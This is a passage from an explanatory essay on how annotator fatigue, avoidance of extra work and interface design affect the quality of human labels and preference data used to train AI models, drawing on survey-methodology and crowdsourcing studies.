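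Much of the stability could come from selection, because these workers could stop whenever they liked. Suppose Ben gets 90% of comparisons right for three hours and 70% after that. If he goes home when he feels tired, his record shows a steady 90%. If his employer keeps him for eight hours, he averages 77.5%. Hata and colleagues compared each worker's start with the same worker's end, so the later averages can't have been raised by weak workers leaving. But this comparison doesn't show how people would have done if they had kept going. The 100-task minimum also excluded about three-quarters of the describers and around 95% of the workers on the other two jobs, including anyone who got fed up quickly. Web surveys also lose about 30% of respondents on average, according to Galesic's *Dropouts on the Web*, so answers to late questions come from the more patient respondents.

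An experiment in the same paper shows workers leaving in this way. Hata and colleagues hired 1,134 people to check image descriptions and hid obvious test items among them. Workers had to get either 70% or 96% of their last 30 test items right to be sure their work would be accepted. Accuracy was between 93% and 95% under both rules, with no significant difference. But when workers under the strict rule could see their score, 200 of 267 stopped once it had dropped below 96%. Under the lenient rule, nearly everyone carried on after their accuracy dipped, and their scores often recovered.

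The strict rule probably drove out good workers, because it allowed only one mistake in 30, and someone who is right 95% of the time will make two or more mistakes in about 45% of sets of 30. Annotators on contracts with fixed shifts or daily quotas can't leave so easily, so the steady accuracy of people who could stop at will is weak evidence about them.

### Longer runs of the same label

Agreement fell sharply in a much smaller project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. After a training round, they worked through seven batches, and their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first to 0.60 in the last. Runs of identical labels averaged 1.4 to 1.5 labels in training and 1.7 to 1.9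 in the last two batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot" labelling. The pattern was clear for two students and weaker for the third.

Run length needs a baseline, however. If labels come in random order and label *i* makes up a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of them, the average run is about:

$$\text{expected run length} = \frac{1}{1 - \sum p_i^2}$$

The published dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so runs of the same label should average 1.6. If only 5% of the tweets in a batch were positive and the rest were evenly divided, a careful annotator's runs would average 1.8. A change in the mix of tweets could therefore produce the whole increase. The baseline is easier to set for comparisons with randomised sides, because an honest annotator's runs of "left" and "right" will average 2 whatever the batch contains. The threshold that Abdulmumin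 and colleagues suggest, an average run of 1.8, would flag nearly everyone on such a task.

Agreement can also fall for reasons other than fatigue. The sharpest fall, from 0.82 to 0.64, came in a batch that coincided with tests and assignment deadlines at the students' university. The students also began labelling the same tweets further apart in time. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. That might keep their standards consistent, but people who work at the same time may also compare answers, which raises agreement without making the labels more accurate.

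The students' speed doesn't reliably show how careful they were. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but most of that drop came while agreement was still high. The times were also about the same whether or not the students agreed on a tweet. The study had three annotators and no randomisation, so it can't separate the effects of tiredness from those of exams, scheduling or a change in the material.

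### Strain that changes preferences

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, predict that annotators who spend long periods with distressing material will increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If many annotators shifted in this way, collecting more data would not correct the bias, though it can partly overcome the noise from tired annotators who click at random.

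Suppose annotators make 20% of judgments in this state, and it raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points. If the two answers would otherwise have split the votes evenly, the reward model would learn to score the comforting one about 0.12 higher. This gap is small, but it would recur on every similar prompt, and training would push the chatbot towards comforting answers.

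The numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence from preference annotators. Most of the evidence for strain comes from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive posts. They propose an audit that uses timestamps to estimate session lengths and gaps between judgments, and checks whether annotators' preferences drift as more of their recent prompts are distressing. The audit would have to account for changes in topic, guidelines and model version. The most direct test of their idea needs records that only the companies have. A company could improve on the audit by assigning distressing prompts at random, then giving all annotators the same comparisons.

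### Session caps, breaks and rotation

Splitting work into shorter sessions to limit tiredness has had disappointing results in survey research. *Modular Survey Design* compared a 30-minute survey given in one piece with the same survey split into two 15-minute parts. Fewer people completed the split version, and measurement error did not fall. Annotators who are paid for each session have more reason to return. Lost income may be the bigger problem for them, because someone who reaches the cap on one project can make up the pay on another while just as tired. A developer who sets a cap should set it in minutes, because a limit of 60 comparisons allows a much longer session once each comparison includes an explanation.

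There is little evidence that breaks help annotators. Hata and colleagues cite research in which people misjudged how much rest they needed and returned to work only partly recovered, which is an argument for scheduled breaks over optional ones. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend a break or a discussion when an annotator gives the same label too many times in a row. They also recommend repeating a few items at the start of each batch to catch drifting standards, but they tested neither recommendation.

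Rotation has better support. In a split questionnaire, each person answers only some of the questions, and statisticians estimate the missing answers from the rest. Peytchev and Peytcheva simulated this by deleting the diet and exercise answers of a random third of the people who had answered those questions early in the questionnaire. The resulting averages were off by 0.06 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.39 when everyone answered late. The method preserved relationships between answers less well. The diet and exercise ratings explained 18% to 22% of the variation in body mass index, depending on how the researchers filled the gaps, compared with 25% for the complete early answers and 17% for the late ones. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, reduced the error in the estimated answers by choosing the most informative questions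 to ask.

An annotation project could rotate its extra questions in the same way, asking Ana about factual errors on one pair and for a written reason on another. That should work well for learning how common a fault is, but less well when training needs the reason for one particular judgment, which nobody can reliably fill in afterwards. Developers can also easily shuffle the order of pairs for each annotator, so that no pair gets all its judgments from people at the end of a shift. If they scatter comparisons with known answers through the same sessions and require explanations from a random half of annotators, they can see whether accuracy falls faster in that half. They would also need to count the people who quit, because the half that writes explanations could look better if its tired members had left.

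## Do annotators change their answer to avoid writing an explanation?

Annotators make unintended mistakes when they are tired, but they can also read carefully, reach a judgment, and then record a different one to save work. Suppose Ana has noticed the bleach and thinks answer A is much better. On her project, clicking "much better" opens a box for reasons, while clicking "slightly better" brings up the next pair. She has learned this after a few pairs, so she clicks "slightly better". Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting, which means choosing an inaccurate answer to avoid follow-up questions.

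### Filter questions

Most of the evidence comes from filter questions, which determine who gets further questions. For example, an interviewer asks whether someone has ever had a part-time job, and only people who say yes have to give the dates, hours and industry. These follow-ups come immediately after each yes in the interleafed format, and after all the filter questions in a section in the grouped format.

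Both formats use the same questions, but only the interleafed format lets people learn that answering yes leads to follow-up questions while they still have filter questions to answer. Bach, Eckman and Daikeler (2020), in *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*, compared the formats in four datasets. Each survey randomly assigned people to a format.

| Survey | Respondents | Filter questions | Follow-ups per yes | Fewer yeses when interleafed |
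|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, telephone, 2011 | 1,200 | 18 | 4 | 4.5 points |
| Netherlands, web, April 2012 | 3,767 | 13 | 2 | 6.3 points |
| Netherlands, web, May 2012 | 3,601 | 13 | 2 | 7.7 points |
| United States, face to face, 2013 | 304 | 16 | Up to 6 | 3.3 points |

The difference in the American survey could be due to chance (p = 0.066). In the other surveys, the gap is roughly one fewer "yes" answer per person. People who had been hard to recruit did not misreport significantly more than willing participants, so hiring keener annotators may not solve the problem.

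Early experiments on filter questions asked about mental health, so people may have said no out of embarrassment. *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format* (Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues, 2011) therefore used mostly harmless topics. The format still affected people's answers, and the effect grew as they answered more filters and was larger when the follow-ups were harder, as one would expect if people were learning to avoid work. Writing a paragraph is harder than answering most survey follow-ups.

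Agreement bias is another possible explanation. The grouped format may encourage people to say yes, which would produce the same gap even if everyone answered truthfully in the interleafed format, so comparing the two formats can't show which explanation is right. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, tested both explanations by linking answers from the German telephone survey to administrative records. If people avoid follow-ups, the records should show false denials in the interleafed format, whereas habitual agreement should lead to false claims in the grouped format. The researchers found strong support for avoidance and less for habitual agreement. The grouped format produced more accurate answers, although avoidance did not occur everywhere.

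Kreuter and colleagues also checked some answers and found no evidence that grouping made the filter answers more accurate. Grouping also left more of the follow-up questions unanswered. In both experiments, people said yes less often when follow-ups came immediately, but the results differ on how much accuracy a survey gains by delaying them.

Bach and Eckman (2018), in *Motivated misreporting in web panels*, ran the Dutch experiment in two consecutive months to test whether people get better at avoiding questions with practice. The gap between formats was slightly larger in May, but they found no support for the idea that answers get worse over time. People apparently do most of this learning within one questionnaire. If so, an annotator who sees the same form hundreds of times a day would start avoiding the explanation box in the first session, and a short pilot should reveal it.

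Even small effects can matter in an important survey. The US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which helps determine the official inflation rate, uses mostly interleafed filters. Eckman reports in *Underreporting of Purchases in the U.S. Consumer Expenditure Survey* that half of its field staff said respondents frequently or very frequently learned that a yes would prolong the interview. She could not experiment on the official survey, so she gave 2,198 people a web survey that imitated it in both formats and used their answers to estimate what the official respondents would have said. Reported purchases in three sections appeared to be about 5 percentage points too low.

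### Annotators who had to correct an AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, looked for the same behaviour in annotation. They recruited 2,784 Americans through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each annotator saw ten tables of emissions. Above each table was a figure that the researchers had chosen but attributed to an AI, and the annotator had to say whether it was correct. Experts had already established the right answers.

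The experiment varied three things, which gave eight conditions:

- Half of the annotators had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the annotators could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95, if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, on which four figures were wrong and three were correct. Annotators who had to supply corrections marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors, as the researchers had predicted, but also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was 68% when corrections were required and 66% when they were not (p = 0.028).

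An annotator who becomes reluctant to mark anything as wrong will make more mistakes on wrong figures and fewer on right ones. Suppose the extra work makes annotators miss 3 percentage points more of the errors and reject 4 points fewer of the correct figures. With four wrong figures and three correct ones, the change in accuracy is:

$$\frac{(3 \times 4) - (4 \times 3)}{7} = 0$$

If only one figure in ten were wrong, the same behaviour would raise accuracy by 3.3 points, even though annotators would miss more errors. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect this avoidance, and a project should count missed errors and false corrections separately.

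For one table in the experiment, reluctance to type a number could have led annotators to the right answer, which was to accept the table's figure. Seeing why the figure was correct required knowing two different ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of annotators accepted it.

The two-point gain in accuracy is doubtful. It disappeared in a regression that controlled for annotators' demographics, attitudes to AI and time on the task, while the drop in corrections remained. However, the requirement to enter a value may change how long people take, so controlling for time could remove part of its effect. The safest reading is that the requirement changed which mistakes people made, with little effect on how many they made.

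Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures had a clear effect. The bonus was small and most people could not win it. Beck and colleagues review earlier experiments on performance pay, which had mixed results. Annotators' attitudes mattered more. Those sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall.

Entering a number takes seconds, and the job had only ten tables. Beck and colleagues suggest that having to enter one might feel more burdensome in a longer task. Writing a reason would also take more effort than entering a number, but an ordinary pairwise comparison has no suggested answer that annotators could accept to avoid the work.

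A closer parallel comes from doctors who are asked to justify prescriptions in writing. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes an alert that appears when a doctor orders an antibiotic for an infection that doesn't call for one. To keep the order, the doctor has to type a reason, which goes into the patient's record for colleagues to see. The doctor can cancel the order without typing anything. A pilot found no significant effect, but in a larger trial the alert reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points, according to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. The designers wanted doctors to change their decision, and the alert also reminded them of the guideline and put their reputation at stake, so the trial can't show how much of the drop came from the effort of writing.

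### Screen layout can change labels too

Annotators' answers can change with the screen layout even when no answer leads to extra questions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. A tweet could receive both labels. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts and collected three judgments of every tweet in each layout.

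| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

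Annotators used each label least often when both were on a single screen. That fits satisficing, since someone who has ticked one box can move on without considering the other. Kern and colleagues suspect that this is the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators who went through all their tweets twice used each label less often when it came in the second round, perhaps because they were tired. There is no agreed set of right answers for hate speech, so we can't tell from the experiment which layout was the most accurate.

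The researchers then trained copies of BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each layout. They tested the copies on other tweets, with labels from all five layouts combined. For offensive language, the copies trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the rest. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on tweets with and without the label. Copies did not generally do better when tested on labels from their own layout, so a simple mismatch between training and test labels doesn't explain the gap. For hate speech, the single-screen copies were in the middle of the range.

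These differences are modest, but they complicate any before-and-after comparison. If labels change after a developer adds a text box, annotators may be avoiding the box or reacting to a different screen.

### When only "much better" opens a text box

Some developers may want reasons only for strong preferences, since those seem likely to be the most informative. Suppose annotators compare answers on a scale with three strengths, and only "much better" opens a text box. Suppose also that a quarter of the annotators who think an answer is much better click "slightly better" to avoid writing an explanation.

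| Strength | What annotators think | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 500 | 550 |
| Better | 300 | 300 |
| Much better | 200 | 150 |

Every annotator still picks the answer they prefer, so a developer who uses only the direction of each choice loses nothing. The harm occurs when training also uses the strength of the preference. One method in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gives the three strengths weights of 1, 2 and 3. With this method, the average weight falls from 1.7 to 1.6, and for pairs where annotators consider one answer much better, it falls from 3 to 2.5. The reward model therefore gets a weaker training signal from the pairs where the difference matters most, such as the one with the bleach.

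Collecting more judgments doesn't help, because the errors all go in the same direction. The true share of "much better" is 20%, but the recorded share is 15%. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 independent judgments shrinks the margin of error around that 15% from about 2.2 percentage points to about 0.2, which makes the developer more certain of the wrong figure.

If a developer knew that a quarter of these annotators avoid the box, they could correct the total by dividing 150 by 0.75. But 50 of the 550 "slightly better" records would still be wrong, and the developer couldn't tell which from the data. The explanations would also come only from annotators willing to write them.

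Annotators can also change their answers on other parts of a form to avoid extra work. They may mark fewer faults if marking a passage as faulty opens a list of reasons. They may also declare more ties if they have to explain a preference but not a tie.

### Where to put the request

Some ways to reduce avoidance take little effort. In experiments reported in *The salience of survey burden and its effect on response behavior* (Kreuter, Eckman and Tourangeau, 2019), people said yes to more filter questions when the follow-up questions varied and felt less repetitive. Greying out the questions that people no longer had to answer made avoidance worse, presumably by showing them how much work they would save by answering no. A text box that stays grey until someone clicks "much better" would make the extra work equally obvious.

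Developers could also use the grouped format, asking for explanations after a batch of comparisons. Annotators will expect the request by their second batch, but the method may still work. In the Dutch experiment, many people in the May round had also taken part in April, and the grouped format still produced more yes answers. However, those people had a month to forget, while an annotator may have only a few minutes between batches.

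Delay also makes the explanations harder to give. In *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, Clark-Fobia, Kephart and Nelson (2018) analysed 59 interviews about household spending. With grouped questions, some people described the wrong purchase or forgot that they had said yes. Of the 15 people who tried both formats, ten strongly preferred immediate follow-ups. Eckman reports in *Motivated Misreporting* that smartphone users have also given poorer follow-up answers than other respondents, especially in the grouped format. An annotation screen can show the pair again, whereas a survey can't show people their past purchases. But the annotator then has to reread both answers, and may come up with a new reason instead of recalling the original.

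Grouping seems more useful within a single pair. Survey respondents report more jobs when they are first asked how many they have had than when they are asked about one job in detail and then asked whether there was another. An annotator could mark every fault in an answer before giving reasons. Because the answer is still on the screen, the annotator loses little by waiting to explain.

Requiring an explanation for every answer removes the incentive more directly. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), 64 students had to justify briefly why they accepted or rejected each of eight AI suggestions for their writing. The drawback is that annotators have to explain easy and uninformative choices too. They may still avoid work by skipping pairs, if the form allows it, or by writing very little.

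Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the AI's figures and another correct the ones marked as wrong. The judges then have no reason to avoid marking errors. This should work well for factual faults, because anyone who knows about wool can explain the problem with bleach. It works less well for preferences. If Ana likes answer A because it is short and Ben has to explain her choice, he will write about the carpet, and the developer will get a good reason for choosing A that isn't Ana's.

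Random selection lets the same person judge and explain. The annotator makes a choice that can't be changed, and the software then decides at random whether to ask for a reason, regardless of the answer. Suppose a reason takes 60 seconds to write. If the software asks only after "much better", choosing "slightly better" saves the full minute. If it asks after a random 10% of all choices, every answer takes an average of six extra seconds and switching saves no time. A developer who particularly wants reasons for strong preferences could ask after 20% of "much better" choices and 5% of the others. Switching would then save nine seconds on average, which leaves some incentive to misreport, but far less than saving a full minute would.

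Randomly selecting which choices annotators must explain seems the best default when a project needs their own reasons, although none of these experiments tested it on preference annotators. Annotators can't avoid writing by changing an answer, they don't have to explain every choice, and they can explain the selected ones while they are still fresh. How many choices to sample depends on the project's budget.

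A developer who already uses a conditional box can measure how much it distorts answers by switching a random half of the annotators to randomly selected explanation requests and comparing how often each half chooses "much better". Detecting a difference between 15% and 20% would take about 900 independent comparisons in each half, and more if each annotator contributes many of them.

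## Does having to give a reason make a label more accurate?

Developers might accept some tiredness and avoidance if annotators labeled more accurately when they had to justify their labels. The strongest evidence that they do comes from crowdsourcing experiments in which people copied or highlighted the passage that supported their answer. Looking for that passage may lead an annotator to a better label. The passage also gives developers extra data for training a model, which was the original reason for collecting it.

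### Highlighted phrases as training data

The label "positive" doesn't show a machine-learning model which of the hundreds of words in a film review matter. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) therefore had people highlight the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it.

Their classifier gave each word a weight and added up the weights of the words in a review, so a high total meant a positive review. For each highlighted phrase, the researchers also made a copy of the review without it. If *x* is a positive review, *v* is the copy and *w* stands for the weights, training pushed the classifier to satisfy:

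$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \geq \mu$$

The model's total score had to fall by at least μ when a highlighted phrase was deleted. If μ is 0.5 and deleting "the romance was enchanting" lowers the total only from 2.0 to 1.9, training gives those words more weight. With the largest training set, the highlighted phrases raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors.

This shows that highlights can help a classifier, but not that highlighting makes people better at labelling. One of the researchers had marked the phrases in 1,800 reviews that already had correct labels. In a separate test, four annotators labelled some reviews with highlighting and others without. They were right 92% to 97% of the time, which left little room for improvement. With highlighting, three of them took roughly twice as long and the fourth took about 4.5 times as long.

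### Copying an excerpt from a web page

*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) tested whether asking workers for an excerpt to support their label improves the label. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis. Workers on Mechanical Turk read a search topic and a web page, then rated the page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one version of the task they gave only the rating, and in another they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. In a third, reviewers checked a first worker's rating and excerpt.

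In each version, the researchers collected five ratings per page for 700 pages. They compared the ratings with expert judgments from TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search engines. In the last column of the table, "relevant" and "highly relevant" are different answers.

| Method | Workers per page | Correct (relevant or not) | Correct (three levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 1 | 65% | 47% |
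| Rating and excerpt | 1 | 80% | 64% |
| Rating and excerpt, then one reviewer | 2 | 85% | 75% |
| Rating only, majority vote | 5 | 84% | 74% |
| Rating and excerpt, majority vote | 5 | 92% | 84% |
| Rating and excerpt, filtered by overlap, majority vote | 5 | 96% | 91% |
| Rating and excerpt, then four reviewers | 5 | 96% | 93% |

Individual workers who gave an excerpt with their rating were 15 percentage points more accurate than those who gave only a rating, and they agreed with each other more (kappa of 0.79 versus 0.61). The researchers did not use the excerpts to get this improvement. But the workers who gave only a rating were a weak baseline. TREC's experts considered 54% of the pages relevant, so someone who called every page relevant would have scored 54%. Kutlu and colleagues also let anyone take part and used no test questions to remove careless workers.

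The published figures are also not quite consistent with each other. A kappa of 0.79 means that two workers agreed at least 89.5% of the time. A majority vote would do best if every split was three to two in favour of the right answer. In that case, if single workers were right 80% of the time, the vote could have been right on at most 87% of pages. Favourable ties on the four-point scale could raise that to about 90%, but the reported figure is 92%. The exact size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, though its direction is the same in every comparison. The improvement also appears in the 43% of ratings that remained after some of the data was later lost. In that subset, people who had rated at least 20 pages were right 63% of the time without an excerpt and 78.5% with one. For everyone else, the figures were 61.5% and 74.7%.

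### Did people work harder, or did different people do the work?

Kutlu and colleagues think excerpts help because inventing a plausible one takes at least as much effort as doing the task honestly. Workers can click a rating in a second, but to find a supporting passage they have to look through the page, which is most of the work of rating it honestly. Workers may also worry more about getting caught, because a requester can check an excerpt quickly.

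This explanation is plausible but not entirely convincing, because a careless worker can copy the first three sentences of any page in a few seconds, and many pages open with a summary that would pass a quick check. The researchers inferred the effect on effort from the higher accuracy. They did not watch or interview people as they worked, and suggest that others do so.

Another possibility is that careless workers avoided the excerpt task. People on Mechanical Turk choose their own jobs, and both versions paid five cents a page. Suppose half of the ratings without excerpts came from people who guessed and were right 50% of the time, and half came from careful people who were right 80% of the time. Overall accuracy would be 65%. If the excerpt requirement drove away everyone who guessed, accuracy would rise to 80% without anyone trying harder.

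Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that equal pay may have led people to avoid the task, abandon it or rush. They found that experienced workers did a similar share of the ratings in both versions of the task, but experienced workers can also be careless. In an earlier pilot with 70 pages, they paid ten cents for a rating with an excerpt and five cents for one without. The results followed much the same pattern, so equal pay probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But higher pay may itself attract more careful people.

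On an open marketplace, requiring excerpts can improve the data just by putting careless people off the task. A company with 40 contractors on hourly contracts already has its workforce, so it will benefit only if the requirement makes the same people more accurate. It could test this by requiring excerpts for a random selection of items and comparing each contractor's mistakes on items with and without the requirement.

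### Filtering labels by overlapping excerpts

Excerpts can also help to decide which labels to trust. Kutlu and colleagues expected careful people who read the same page to copy similar passages, especially if they stopped at the first one that would do. Their better filter works in four steps:

1. A program compares the excerpts in pairs. Five workers make ten pairs, and each pair gets a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on how many characters match.
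2. It takes the highest score for that page and rounds it down to the nearest tenth to set a threshold.
3. It keeps every worker whose excerpt reaches the threshold with at least one other worker's excerpt, and discards the rest.
4. The remaining workers vote.

Suppose Ana and Ben's excerpts have a similarity of 0.87, Ben and Cleo's have 0.82, and every other pair is below 0.4. The threshold is 0.8, so the program keeps Ana, Ben and Cleo and discards the other two annotators, Dev and Eli. If Ana and Ben rated the page relevant and the other three did not, "not relevant" wins by three votes to two before filtering, and "relevant" wins by two to one afterward.

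The filter raised five-worker accuracy from 92% to 96%. One of the researchers rated 200 of the pages without seeing the expert judgments and matched them 95% of the time, so 96% is about as high as this measurement can go. However, Kutlu and colleagues report that the same filter lowered accuracy in a 2018 follow-up study.

This design could let two lazy workers outvote three careful ones. Workers could type a fixed sentence if a page's text did not help, for instance because the topic called for a map, and they did so about 10% of the time. If two workers type that sentence, their similarity is 1, which sets the threshold at 1. The program then discards everyone whose excerpt doesn't exactly match another worker's.

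Careful people also highlight different words. In *Explaining Why* (2022), Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues had 332 people label the same ten film reviews, and most of them also highlighted the words that supported their label. Almost everyone agreed on the labels, but agreement on the highlighted words was only about 0.3 on a scale similar to kappa. Some people marked a few words, while others marked more than a quarter of the text.

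The interface had a large effect on what people highlighted, while the wording of the instructions had little. The typical participant marked 14.2% of the words if they could drag the mouse across a phrase, but 5.7% if they had to click each word separately. In one review, half of the people who could drag marked the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen". Three of the 18 who had to click did the same, and most of the 18 marked a shorter part of it. An overlap filter would penalise some of these differences even though the labels were right. It probably works best when there is one obvious passage to find and the interface gives annotators little choice about how much to mark.

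### A second worker as reviewer

In the third version of the web page task, reviewers saw the page along with a rating and excerpt from someone called Tom. They either agreed with Tom or gave a different rating, and explained their decision in a text box. With one reviewer, accuracy was 85%, about the same as a vote among five people who gave only ratings. Four reviewers together corrected 82% of the first workers' mistakes and introduced no new ones.

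Some of those mistakes were slips. For a search about adopting dogs, one worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" but copied a passage inviting visitors to adopt rescue dogs. A reviewer noticed that the excerpt contradicted the rating. The same check would work on AI outputs. If Ben accidentally clicks B in the carpet comparison but highlights B's advice to use bleach as a serious fault, a reviewer can see that he probably meant A.

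The experiment doesn't show how much the excerpts contributed to this success. Reviewers also got a second look at the page and had to write their own reason, and no group saw Tom's rating without his excerpt. Their high agreement (0.85) is also less impressive than it looks, because all four started from the same rating and passage. A persuasive but wrong excerpt could mislead them all in the same way, although the accuracy figures suggest this rarely happened.

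### How much longer it takes

Kutlu and colleagues conclude that providing excerpts adds almost no time, because workers took an average of 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. Those averages cover only workers who had rated at least 20 pages. These workers made up 8% of the total, or about 33 people in each version, and produced roughly half of the ratings. New workers took much longer, and their times fell more slowly when they had to provide excerpts. Anyone who found copying tedious could leave after a few pages, so the people who stayed were probably the fastest at it.

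Other researchers have measured much larger increases:

| Study | What people marked | Time compared with a label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kutlu and colleagues | One excerpt of two or three sentences | 1.1 times, for experienced workers |
| Zaidan and colleagues | 5 to 11 phrases per film review | 1.6 to 4.5 times |
| Sullivan and colleagues | Words and phrases in film reviews | 2.5 times |
| Joshi and colleagues | Words in short film reviews | 1.9 times |

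The number of passages probably explains much of the difference. Kutlu and colleagues asked workers for only one excerpt, so they could stop at the first suitable one, while people who highlighted film reviews marked several phrases. The length of the basic task also matters. Marking passages added only 9% to the time when CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators compared long answers.

The last row of the table comes from *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which timed 178 Mechanical Turk workers on 200 short reviews. Workers took 141 seconds to give a label, 110 seconds to highlight the reasons for a label they were given, and 263 seconds to do both. Combining the tasks therefore saved no time, although it had made Zaidan and colleagues' annotators quicker. More than two minutes is a long time to decide whether a short review is positive, so the timings may include time when workers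 were reading instructions or distracted.

Joshi and colleagues then compared two ways of using the same annotation time. In 48 hours, workers could label 1,229 more reviews, or label 657 and highlight the reasons. The researchers trained a language model on each set and tested it on pairs made up of a review and a version they had altered to change its meaning. The model got both versions right 77.1% of the time with labels alone and 78.7% with highlights. The gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the highlights roughly made up for having half as many new reviews. Highlighting generally made little difference on ordinary reviews like those in the training data.

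### When workers read each other's reasons

Reasons can also improve labels by changing other people's minds. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, had workers decide whether a sentence showed that someone had lived in a particular place, which depended on some surprisingly intricate rules. Some workers wrote a justification. Others who had given the opposite answer then read it and could change their minds. For the same money, this method was right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for a simple majority vote. (Kutlu and colleagues summarise this study as finding that extra labels were the better buy, but Drapeau and colleagues' own figures show the opposite.)

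Bad arguments also changed people's minds. In an early version, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer because of a bad argument as fixed a wrong one because of a good argument. Drapeau and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only workers whose explanations scored as fairly complex on a readability formula. That filter would be much less useful now that anyone can get complex prose from a chatbot.

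*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) let workers who disagreed argue in a live chat. On 23 hard questions of the same kind, the chats raised workers' accuracy by an average of 16.7 percentage points, while reading a single opposing argument raised it by 6.8. A chat took 225 seconds of each worker's time, compared with 14 seconds for reading an argument and reconsidering. Workers had an average of 7.7 chats or read 16.8 arguments, so the chats took about 29 minutes per person and the arguments about four.

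The chats raised accuracy even more on word puzzles with many possible answers, from 66.7% to 98.8% among 12 workers. But people who had taken part in chats were not significantly better at later questions they answered alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers who need ordinary training data may do better to collect more labels, even if some are wrong. They would save discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions.

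In these experiments, workers improved after seeing someone else's reasons, so the results don't show that writing a reason improves the writer's own label. Kutlu and colleagues cite an image-labelling study by Chang and colleagues that tested this more directly and found that asking for written justifications did not raise accuracy when nobody used them afterwards.

### Excerpts or free text?

Only the workers in the web page study became more accurate, possibly because they copied excerpts, while the workers in Chang and colleagues' study wrote free text. To copy an excerpt, people have to return to the material, but they can write "A is clearer and more helpful" without looking at it again. The two studies also used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

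Excerpts are easier to check than written comments because a program can confirm that the passage appears in the original, measure its length and compare it with the passages other people chose. Kutlu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a requester required written comments and received a lot of unhelpful text that was hard to filter out automatically.

But an excerpt can't express everything an annotator knows. The most useful passage in the carpet comparison is B's instruction to apply bleach, but someone who doesn't know that bleach damages wool won't understand why Ben highlighted it. He also can't highlight a warning that an answer should have included but didn't. Workers in the web page study had a similar problem with irrelevant pages, since no short passage proves that the rest of a page is irrelevant, and some entered "N/A". The researchers considered asking for excerpts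 only when a page was relevant, but feared that people would then choose "not relevant" to save effort.

The same passage can also support opposite conclusions. One of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators labelled a review positive and highlighted a sentence saying that the film came together despite its many flaws. Another labelled it negative and highlighted part of the same sentence. Sullivan and colleagues asked some people to mark evidence for both the label they chose and the one they rejected. The typical person found evidence for the rejected label, usually about 4% of the words, but marking both kinds took 3.8 times as long as giving a label alone.

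For most comparisons of AI outputs, a highlighted passage with a short optional comment seems better than either alone. The highlight shows where the annotator looked, and the comment can supply a missing fact, such as what bleach does to wool. Making the comment optional should reduce filler, although some annotators will leave it empty even when their reason isn't obvious.

### Comparing AI outputs

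The web page results are most likely to carry over to comparisons in which one answer contains a clear mistake. An annotator who has to find evidence may then notice the mistake, but this depends on which answer the evidence must come from. If Ana can support her choice of A with a passage from A, she can copy one of its two sentences without ever reading about the bleach. Having to mark the worst passage in B would make her look at B. It would therefore be better to ask annotators for a fault in the rejected answer, with an option to say that there isn't one.

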